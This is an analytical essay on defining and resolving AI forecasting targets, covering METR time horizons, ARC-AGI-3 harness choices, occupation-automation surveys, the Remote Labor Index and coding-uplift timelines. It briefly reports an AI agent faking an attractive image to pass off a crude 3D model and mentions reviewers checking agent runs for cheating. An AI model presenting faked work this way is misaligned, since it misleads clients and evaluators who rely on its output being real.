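A battery gives no credit for progress until a system passes the last test. The time horizon, by contrast, is a number that rises as AI improves. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. Forecasters also use it to predict when AI will automate coding. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculates it:

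1. METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. In January 2026, METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228.
2. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks.
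3. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.
4. METR fits a logistic curve, which gives the agent's chance of success for each length of task.

The curve has a simple form. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours, then

p ÷ (1 − p) = (H ÷ t)^k

where *H* is the 50% time horizon and *k* measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *H*, the odds are even. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is H ÷ 4^(1/k). For a model with *H* = 12 hours and *k* = 1, it is 3 hours.

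The two horizons are not independent measurements, because *H* and *k* determine the whole curve. In a note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) points out that improving on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon. Suppose the model above starts to succeed at a few very long tasks, which raises *H* to 14 and flattens the curve to *k* = 0.8. Its 80% horizon drops from 3 hours to about two and a half, even if it does as well as before on every short task. The estimates also depend on modelling choices. In a March 2026 analysis, METR estimated that its 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% higher, but found it hard to rule out anything from no increase to a 50% one.

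A three-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the AI works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR's human testers come to each task without background, much as a new hire or freelancer would, so a three-hour horizon does not mean that the AI can do three hours of an employee's job. Even within METR's tasks, success is uneven. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

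LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, forecast the 80% horizon in a survey that opened on April 20, 2026. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Superforecasters, people whose past forecasts were unusually accurate, expected 3.5 hours, and the public expected 3. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. That was already above the public's median and only 18 minutes below the experts', with almost eight months of the year left.

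METR published its latest results in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The article relays a report in The Information and does not give the success rate, so the figure can't be compared directly with LEAP's forecast. If it is a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and *k* is about 1, then the 80% horizon is about 10 hours. Doubling May's 3.1 hours every 3.6 months gives about 11 hours.

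Both figures are calculated rather than measured, but if they are roughly right, AI has reached three times the level the median expert forecast for the end of 2026. It has also passed another of LEAP's targets, an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median expert expected AI to reach it by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028 and the median member of the public by 2037.

Fast progress also makes the horizon harder to measure, because the test runs out of tasks that are hard enough. In January 2026 the best model had a 50% horizon of about five hours, and Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, expected a record of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, when the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, she already thought she had been much too conservative (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). But the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to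 66 hours, so its true horizon could have been barely above the old record or nearly three times her year-end forecast.

Since May, METR has warned on its page that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. In June, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. The November update adds much longer tasks, but their lengths are estimates. The answer to a forecasting question about a 100-hour horizon would therefore depend on both what AI can do and METR's estimates of how long the tasks would take people.

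### ARC-AGI-3 and the test setup

An AI's score also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. The harness determines which tools the model can use and what information carries over from one step to the next. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, shows how large the effect can be.

ARC-AGI-3 contains 135 small turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. People can solve all of them. The score depends partly on how many actions the AI needs compared with the median person who completed the same level. At launch, frontier models scored under 1%. Some weeks later, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*.

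| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% | Every level cleared, with a harness from Nvidia |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can keep notes between moves but loses the rest of its reasoning. The adapted harness keeps OpenAI's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The choice of harness affected the score more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted harness, 34 points higher than at maximum effort on the standard one.

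OpenAI and ARC Prize had already argued about this in August. The Decoder reports OpenAI's view that a benchmark always measures the technical setup along with the model, and ARC Prize's reply that only a standard setup allows fair comparisons. ARC Prize also believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. A forecaster can choose a score according to the forecast's purpose, and the standard score is better for comparing models from different companies. The adapted score is the better guide to what customers can build, because any developer can use the same features, as TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes.

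A forecasting question has to specify the test harness. "Will an AI score at least 95% on ARC-AGI-3 by the end of 2026?" would have resolved Yes in September on the adapted harness, but on the standard harness GPT-6.2 Astra was still about 25 points short in November.

A forecast question can name its data source and still be ambiguous. ARC Prize's *Results* lists one ARC-AGI-3 score per model, with GPT-5.6 at 7.78% and GPT-6 at 99.95% in the same column, but the two scores come from different harnesses. A fair comparison puts GPT-5.6 at 7.8% and GPT-6 at 62.7%. TNW compared the mismatched scores in its launch coverage and later corrected the error. Company announcements are even less stable. OpenAI changed five figures in its Astra launch post after publishing it, including the model's hallucination rate, which for a while read 2% instead of 4.2%. A question that used the post as its source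 would need to specify which version.

### Benchmarks as forecast targets

Benchmarks are cheap and quick to run compared with other measures of transformative AI. The two Astra runs behind the headline scores cost ARC Prize about $26,000 and $19,000, and METR needs one to two weeks to evaluate a model. Forecasters can therefore learn from their mistakes within months. Cotra found out in seven weeks that her forecast was too low. Scorecards of past AI forecasts, such as the one the writer Benjamin Todd published in October 2026, rely on targets that resolve this quickly. Published scores also let people with very different views of AI argue about the same number.

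One disadvantage is that companies can train their models for the kinds of tasks in a test. *How to game the METR plot* observes that only 14 of METR's tasks were in the range of lengths that determined the leading models' horizons at the time, so one or two extra successes could raise a model's horizon significantly. Many of the tasks in that range were cybersecurity puzzles and machine-learning problems, and a developer could buy more training data of those kinds. Even companies that aren't trying to game the test have good commercial reasons to train models on coding and security, and if they do, the horizon will rise faster than AI's ability at other work.

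The software engineer Steve Newman thought about these problems before METR had published a time horizon. In *Toward Better AI Milestones* (2023), he proposes that a good milestone should:

- be clearly defined and straightforward to evaluate
- indicate real impact on the economy and society
- measure the thing of interest directly, instead of an easier proxy
- not allow degenerate solutions, which meet the wording in a way that misses the point.

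Newman's example of a proxy is the bar exam. Passing it is decent evidence that a person can practise law, but GPT-4 passed it while lacking the memory and reliability that a lawyer needs. His example of a degenerate solution is a 1984 book by a program called Racter, which wrote sentences such as "Happily and sloppily a skipping jackal watches an aloof crow." The book would have met the milestone "an AI publishes a work of fiction", but people were interested in it only because a computer had written it.

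By these standards, the SAT and Winograd criteria are clear but are proxies, and a robot that can only build model cars would be a degenerate solution. The time horizon meets the standards better. Newman had suggested, among other things, a software project that takes a skilled programmer a given number of hours, which is close to what METR later measured. He also foresaw that long tasks would be difficult to time, because timing one person on a one-month task takes a month of that person's work.

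The time horizon's weak point is its connection to real work. METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs, and its follow-up research found that agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. The November update included some tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

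The technology writer Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates of AI time horizons with data on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. He calculates that at 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than the one OpenAI found internally and 41 times longer than Google's. Some of this gap may come from the estimates, which Naam took from an extrapolation based on a general capability index rather than from METR's own measurements, but the extrapolation error would have to be very large to explain all of it.

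Testing AI on real work, as the Remote Labor Index does with paid freelance projects, avoids the proxy problem. But Newman found that such milestones tend to be "self-polluting", because AI changes the work that people have left to do. Suppose the milestone is the share of open requests on public software projects that an AI can handle. Once AI can handle a type of request, people will use it to clear those requests, leaving open the ones it can't handle. The measured share could stay near zero however good AI became. One way around this is to count how many *closed* requests AI handled without help, but that measures the use of AI in general and can't test a new model.

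Newman thought that only two of his own candidates met every standard: acing the Putnam, a notoriously hard mathematics competition for undergraduates, and having a robot do the laundry in a house it has never seen. AI is now well beyond the Putnam. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems. However, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, and five other models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

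## Automation of tasks and occupations

Many forecasters choose targets defined by human work instead of test scores, such as the date when AI can perform most tasks or every occupation. These are usually capability targets, so AI can meet them before any employer replaces a worker. They are closer than test scores to what people want to know, but a forecaster has to decide which work to include, how to add up different kinds of work, and how good and how cheap the AI must be.

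### How much work, and compared with whom

The best-known target of this kind comes from OpenAI's Charter, which describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" could mean 51% or 95%, and it could refer to a share of tasks, wages or hours. The Charter does not specify whether the AI must outperform an average worker or an expert, whether it can cost more than they do, or whether "work" includes physical work such as bricklaying. It also does not set a base year. If people move to new jobs as AI takes over the old ones, AI could do most of the work that existed in 2018, when OpenAI wrote the Charter, but not most of the work that exists when the forecast is judged.

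AI Impacts, a group that surveys AI researchers, defines high-level machine intelligence in terms of every task rather than most tasks. In its surveys, this level is reached when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and consider only whether automation is feasible. Different machines may do different tasks, so no single system has to be general. Because the definition covers every task, the date depends on when machines can meet this standard on the hardest one.

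A 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) used a less demanding threshold. Machines had to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them in 2019. The survey took its tasks from O*NET, a database of American occupations, so someone could count how many tasks on the list machines do better.

LEAP's AGI definition, introduced earlier, applies its 90% threshold separately to each mainly non-physical occupation. An AI that could do all the non-physical tasks in every such occupation except air traffic control, where it could do 85%, would not qualify as AGI, even though it could do well over 99% of these tasks overall. An AI that outperforms staff but costs four times as much could qualify, although few employers would have a reason to switch to it. It would fail the AI Impacts test, which requires machines to be cheaper than workers.

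| Target | Share of work | Compared with | Cost limit | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Charter | "Most economically valuable work" | "Humans" | None stated | Unclear |
| AI Impacts | Every task, or every occupation | Human workers | Cheaper than people | Included |
| 2019 survey | More than 90% of O*NET tasks | Median paid worker in 2019 | None stated | Included |
| LEAP | At least 90% of useful tasks in each occupation | 90th-percentile professional in 2025 | Five times the human cost | Excluded |

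A footnote in the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its results misstates the institute's own definition of AGI. It describes AGI as a commercial system that outperforms "top human performance" on the "vast majority" of non-physical work tasks, which sets a higher standard of skill than the original definition and leaves out the cost limit. Anyone who quotes this version alongside the panel's dates is therefore attaching them to a different target.

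### The AI Impacts survey

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the largest survey of AI researchers up to that time. In October 2023 they emailed people who had published in 2022 at any of six leading AI venues (five conferences and a journal). About 18,500 of the addresses worked, and 2,778 people (15%) replied. Most were offered $50. To keep the survey short, the researchers gave each person a random selection of questions, so 1,714 people gave usable forecasts for all tasks and 774 for all occupations.

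Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of success. The other half gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead, such as 10 and 20. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves. The "median" dates are therefore the dates at which the averaged probability reaches 50%, which may differ from the middle respondent's answer.

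| Feasible for machines | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 50% date in the 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | 2027 | 2047 | 2060 |
| Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | 2164 |

The forecasts depended heavily on how the question was asked. For all tasks, people who named years gave a 50% chance within 17 years, by 2040, while people who gave probabilities reached 50% only after 34 years, in 2057. Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally to get 2047.

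### Why the date for occupations is 69 years later

An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. A consistent forecaster should therefore put the date for occupations no later than the date for tasks, but in this survey the date for occupations was 69 years later. The 2016 survey also had a gap, with dates of 2061 for tasks and 2138 for occupations, and the gap in the 2022 survey was even wider.

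Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations. One is that only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", but this can't explain much. The averaged forecast for tasks was 10% by 2027 and 50% by 2047, so it was perhaps 30% by 2037, when the forecast for occupations was only 10%. If the possibility of disruption explained the whole difference, respondents must have thought there was a two-in-three chance of a disaster that stops automation before 2037, because 0.3 × (1 − 2/3) = 0.1. Some respondents may have thought so, but surely the average respondent did not.

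Respondents may also not have thought of physical work until asked about occupations, or they may have taken "full automation of labor" to mean that employers had replaced all workers, despite the instruction to ignore adoption. Either interpretation would make their forecasts for full automation of labor later.

The order of the questions probably mattered too. Before giving a date for all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of a job that is hard to automate tends to give a later date. The most common answers were jobs in computing and mathematics, close to the respondents' own, and AI has since made some of its fastest progress in those fields. AI Impacts could test this explanation by putting the same list of occupations before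 the question about tasks.

In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the writer Scott Alexander doubts that most respondents had a settled view. He compares the gap to a 2010 poll in which more people supported letting "gays" serve in the military than "homosexuals". People who make up an opinion on the spot are easily swayed by wording, and someone who builds vision software may never have thought about when the last job will disappear.

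Alexander also checked the survey's record on narrower milestones. The 2016 group looked remarkably accurate, with as many milestones arriving early as late. The 2022 group did badly, as nine milestones arrived earlier than it expected, including eight to which it had given less than a 10% chance of arriving so soon. Some had already happened when the survey went out, including a 2019 poker victory that the group predicted for 2027. The median date for AI matching the top competitors in the Putnam mathematics contest was 2051 in the 2016 survey and 2027 in the 2022 survey. AI has already passed that level.

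Quoting either 2047 or 2116 alone is misleading because the gap between them is so large. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* proposes combining the answers about tasks and occupations into one forecast, though its author is only moderately confident that this is an improvement. A combined forecast would better reflect the surveyed researchers' uncertainty, but the resulting date would still depend on how many people were asked each question.

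The survey is also getting old. As of January 2026, the AI Impacts blog had published a reanalysis of the 2023 data and a guide to its methods, but no results from a newer round. LEAP's AGI forecasts are more recent, from April and May 2026. Superforecasters and experts both gave an 80% chance that the panel will recognise AGI before 2100. Assuming it does, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

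LEAP's target should be easier to meet than AI Impacts' in most respects, because it leaves out physical work, ignores up to a tenth of the tasks in each occupation and lets the AI cost more than a person. Yet LEAP's experts gave a slightly later date than the AI researchers had given for every task, despite more than two years of rapid progress between the surveys. LEAP's panel is not limited to AI researchers, and its members were forecasting a vote. The two groups may really disagree about AI, but the gap between forecasts for tasks and for occupations suggests that the wording could easily account for a difference of this size.

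### Choosing the weights

Any target of the form "AI can do *x*% of work" needs a rule for adding up different kinds of tasks. In a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson uses the share of cognitive tasks that AI "could readily perform", with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. A cognitive task is any part of a job that someone could in principle do remotely, or that the brain does, so a plumber does a cognitive task when working out what is wrong with a boiler.

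"Readily" means that organisations would profit from making the changes needed to use the AI, and could finish them within a year if they made it a priority. Suppose an AI can answer a company's customer calls once engineers connect it to the company's records. If the connection would take eight months and pay for itself, the task counts even if the company never makes it, but if it would take three years, the task does not count yet.

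Davidson also distinguishes performing a task from automating it. AI could readily automate a task only if there were enough computing power to run copies of the AI in place of everyone who does it. If an AI could handle customer calls perfectly, but the world had only a tenth of the chips required, it would meet the "perform" target and miss the "automate" one.

He uses these measures to estimate how long AI will take to go from automating 20% of cognitive tasks to automating all of them. He chose 20% because a single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. World output is about $100 trillion a year and roughly half goes to workers, so 20% of their work is worth about $10 trillion a year.

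Davidson guesses that training AI able to perform all cognitive tasks would take about 10,000 times as much "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms) as training AI able to perform a fifth of them. If effective compute grew about threefold a year, that increase would take eight years. His full model, which also includes AI speeding up research and attracting investment, gives a median of about three years, with an 80% range of 0.8 to 12.5 years. The model leaves out delays in deployment.

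The example below shows how much the weights matter. In a hypothetical economy, 100 workers all work the same hours and do ten kinds of task between them. AI learns to do four of these: bookkeeping, translation, transcription and answering customers' emails. Most of the people who did this work move to other jobs, but ten stay because some customers prefer a person.

| | Four tasks AI can do | Six other tasks | AI's share |
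|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 4 | 6 | 40% |
| Workers before AI | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Yearly pay per worker | $35,000 | $45,000 | |
| Wage bill before AI | $1.05 million | $3.15 million | 25% |
| Workers after people change jobs | 10 | 90 | 10% |

The same AI can therefore do 40% of the tasks, 25% of the work weighted by wages, or 10% weighted by the hours that people now work. Both weightings are calculated correctly, but the AI has passed Davidson's 20% starting point if the weights come from the old wage bill and is only halfway to it if they come from current hours.

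Counting tasks is the easiest method to manipulate. Suppose AI can do four of the ten tasks on a list (40%), including "answering customers' emails". Splitting that task into complaints, orders and refunds raises the share to six of twelve (50%) without any change in the AI.

Measuring by current hours has the opposite problem, because the measured share falls as people leave the work that AI does well. If the last ten workers changed jobs, it would reach zero. Current spending has a similar flaw, because a task usually makes up a smaller part of the economy after machines make it very cheap. Davidson's fixed year avoids this, so the figure for the AI in the example stays at 25% even if the workers change jobs.

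Fixed weights go out of date because they give no value to work that appears later. Davidson acknowledges this, and also that the share would be hard to measure in practice. No agency tests AI on every task in the economy and multiplies the results by 2020 wages. Wage weights from a fixed year are still the best of these choices for a forecast that has to be resolved, provided the question lists the tasks and specifies who will test AI on them.

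### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of real freelance work, comes closest to measuring these targets. It contains 240 finished projects, most of them from freelancers on the job site Upwork. They include product designs, animated videos, floor plans, sound effects and video games. Each project has the original brief, any files the worker needed and the work that a professional delivered. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the whole set cost $143,991.

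An AI agent gets the same brief and files. Three human judges then compare its work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that work could meet every item and still fall below professional standards.

In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Other agents delivered corrupted files, or eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes. By mid-2026 Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. In November its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 41.3% at a high effort setting, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, while GPT-6 Astra scored about 21%.

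Part of the early rise came from a better test setup. In 2025 an attempt cost $2.34 on average. For the mid-2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave agents up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a second AI that criticised drafts. It also raised the budget to $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The $150 budget is three-quarters of what the median project cost a client, so an agent could successfully complete a cheap project but cost more than the freelancer. This would count as a success under the automation rate but not under the AI Impacts definition.

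The index also shows the weighting problem in real data. In 2025 Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%, but GPT-5's projects were worth more in total ($1,180, compared with $858 for Grok 4's). Manus completed 2.5% of the projects, but these made up only 1.2% of the total value.

A forecasting question about the index should require human judges. An automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built and tuned on older models gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, while human judges gave it 6.3%. In one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the actual 3D model was a crude, misshapen block. To notice this, a judge has to open the file in design software, which AI agents still do poorly.

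Time horizons are a poor guide to AI performance on remote work. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that took people longer. AI can take minutes to make digital art that would take a person hours, but the models still could not transcribe a short piece of music. Forecasters therefore can't use METR's trend on software tasks to predict when AI will be able to do remote work in general.

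The index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. It makes AI look better than it is by excluding tutoring, project management and other work that depends on clients or colleagues, as well as work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. But Mazeika and colleagues also left out most writing jobs because AI could already do many of them, which makes AI look worse. The share of remote work that AI can do could therefore be higher or lower than a score of 41.3% suggests.

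Freelance projects are also unusually self-contained, whereas employees have to find out what their job requires. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI on their own institute's regular work, including graphic design and planning research, and the AI had to gather the context itself. The best models met 65% of the grading criteria on average, but none of the models in Hong's later test reached the standard for employees. The 65% is not directly comparable with the 41.3% because it gives credit for parts of a task, and a partly finished task may be of little use to an employer.

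Like Davidson's 2020 weights, the index is a fixed basket, but the market is changing. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that clients were asking for different services and new combinations of skills as AI use grew. Mazeika and colleagues argue that an AI able to do all of today's remote work, without having trained for the test, would probably be general enough to learn new jobs as they appear. That is plausible for an AI scoring near 100%, but at 41.3%, new jobs could easily require the skills AI still lacks.

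## Automation of AI research

Some forecasters focus on AI research alone to avoid weighing up every kind of work. If AI could do this research, it could help build better AI, which would then do the research faster. In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland describes how this loop drives *AI 2027*, a scenario he co-wrote. In the scenario, AI takes about a year to go from automating coding to superintelligence, meaning it is much better than the best people at every cognitive task. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study by METR, notes that some economic models similarly predict many years of progress compressed into months.

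AI research employs few people, so automating it would barely change the share of the world's work that AI can do. But a forecaster who expects a strong feedback loop should expect AI to meet most other capability targets soon afterwards.

### Whom a company would rather dismiss

The AI Futures Project, the small group behind *AI 2027*, forecasts three milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder and Top-Expert-Dominating AI, and the group's November update defines the Superhuman AI Researcher.

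| Milestone | Test |
|---|---|
| Automated Coder | An AI company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | A company would rather dismiss all its human researchers and rely on AI than have the world's best human researchers without AI |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | AI is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |

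An Automated Coder does not have to be better than people at every part of coding. Suppose a company's engineers and AI together produce 100 units of software a week, while the engineers alone would produce 30 and the AI alone 40. The company would rather lose the engineers than the AI, so it has an Automated Coder, even though losing the engineers would cut its output by 60%. The Superhuman AI Researcher test is harder because the AI has to be worth more than an imaginary team of the world's best researchers, not just the company's own staff.

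On her blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes three thresholds that apply to any sector. AI reaches adequacy when removing all the people would reduce output by less than 100%. It reaches parity when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people would. It reaches supremacy when removing the people would increase output, as in chess, where a human partner adds nothing to a computer. The Automated Coder therefore corresponds roughly to parity in software engineering.

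No major sector had reached adequacy when Cotra wrote. Without modern machinery, farm yields would probably fall by well over 90%, but if nobody did any farm work, output would fall by 100% because the machines would stand idle. The two losses can add up to more than 100% because people and machines depend on each other.

Cotra had earlier defined full automation of AI research with a stricter test than parity. Research counts as fully automated if the leading company could dismiss all its technical staff and its progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%. She calls the 25% threshold arbitrary. The made-up figures below show how a sector could pass each threshold in turn.

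| Loss if the AI goes | Loss if the people go | Threshold reached |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 100% | None |
| 50% | 95% | Adequacy |
| 70% | 55% | Parity |
| 85% | 20% | Cotra's 25% test |
| 95% | None (output rises 10%) | Supremacy |

When Cotra set out these thresholds, she expected AI research to reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later, and supremacy within another year. The choice of threshold alone could therefore move a forecast by about three years.

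AI could become adequate to do AI research on its own without anyone noticing, because no company would hand over all its research to test this. Cotra thought that AI agents left to do all the research would probably get stuck within weeks, but she would not have been totally shocked to learn that they were already adequate. Tens of thousands of agents might advance the field a little over several years, even if they wrote terrible code.

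Parity has the same problem, because a company will keep both its researchers and its AI as long as each adds something. It has a good reason to carry out the dismissal only at supremacy. The definitions also omit how long the dismissal lasts. Many teams could lose their engineers for a week without much harm, but not for a year. A question writer could replace the imaginary dismissal with a trial in which AI runs some real projects alone for a month while staff run similar ones without AI. This would produce a result, though it would be expensive and the projects might not represent all of the company's research.

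### Extrapolating coding uplift

Since nobody can watch a company dismiss its engineers, forecasters need a related quantity that they can track. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, prefer coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate uplift *minus one*, the part that AI adds. The simplest version of their model needs three numbers. Kokotajlo's median estimates in August 2026 were:

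- a current uplift of 2
- a doubling time of five months for uplift minus one
- an uplift of 20 when the Automated Coder arrives.

Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19. This takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, which gives May 2028. With a doubling time of three and a half months, it takes about 15 months, which gives November 2027.

All three inputs are uncertain. A METR study measured an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average uplift of 4 in an April 2026 survey. The company's surveys also showed uplift rising from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, which means that uplift minus one rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and his co-authors lengthened the doubling time to three and a half months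 because one new model, Claude Mythos Preview, was ahead of Anthropic's long-run trend. Kokotajlo settled on five months, partly out of deference to researchers who thought growth was slower.

Changing the starting uplift has a large effect on the date:

| Uplift in August 2026 | Doubling every 5 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | May 2029 | July 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | November 2027 |
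| 4 | September 2027 | May 2027 |

The endpoint matters less, because using the median uplift of 32 for the Automated Coder from the group's full model would add only three or four months to Kokotajlo's 21 months.

Staff surveys are weak evidence for the starting point. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and criticised the survey's sample size, framing and lack of detail. It also cited its own research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. Kokotajlo agrees that employees probably exaggerate, but argues that they would have to exaggerate more and more to create a false trend. That is a reasonable defence of the doubling time, although growing enthusiasm for AI inside a company could make employees exaggerate more over time.

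### Uplift, revenue and time horizon

The AI Futures Project previously relied on METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete, to predict when the Automated Coder would arrive. In August it added uplift and the revenue of the leading AI company, and each author chose how much weight to give each of the three.

| Anchor | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | The level that an Automated Coder implies is fairly clear | Current estimates rely heavily on self-reports |
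| Revenue | It reflects what customers will pay for | It also depends on profit margins and how much computing power serves customers |
| Time horizon | Evaluators can measure it directly | Nobody knows what length of task an Automated Coder implies |

The weakness of the time horizon has already affected published forecasts. In April, Kokotajlo cut the 80% time horizon he thought necessary for the Automated Coder from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the forecast date forward by about six months. Together with faster measured progress, it moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

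All three anchors gave Kokotajlo similar dates, which he took as a reason for more confidence. But he had estimated the inputs for all three himself, so the agreement could partly reflect his general view of AI. The group tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but conceded that it might still have been subconsciously biased.

The three authors' final forecasts for the Automated Coder, after adjusting for what the model leaves out, were much further apart:

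| August 2026 forecast | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

They nearly agreed on the earliest date it could happen but disagreed on the latest. Lifland moved his dates later to allow for unknown mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. He had made a similar adjustment for *AI 2027*, moving the model's date for a slightly stronger coding milestone from December 2028 to 2030. In August he still thought 2030 looked more accurate.

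All these dates are conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible. The group admitted in August that it had been unclear about this. Its supporting documents implied that the dates allowed for government intervention and other non-technical delays, but some authors had assumed there would be none. Part of any change between the older forecasts and the August ones could therefore come from a change of target.

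The August update also graded *AI 2027* and found that events were moving at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed, depending on the metrics and how the authors combined them. The biggest error was in public salience, or how much AI is on people's minds. The survey the authors had chosen showed no increase, but AI seemed much more salient to them than a year earlier, so they wondered whether they should have picked a better measure. The survey may well be a poor measure, but the grade should still count it, because forecasters who replace a metric after seeing the result can excuse almost any miss.

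### METR's estimate for Anthropic

The AI Futures Project's next update relied heavily on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

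The main published evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores since October 2025 had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models reduced the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks or because its earlier figures were too low.

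Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. Unreleased internal models make that interpretation much harder to defend.

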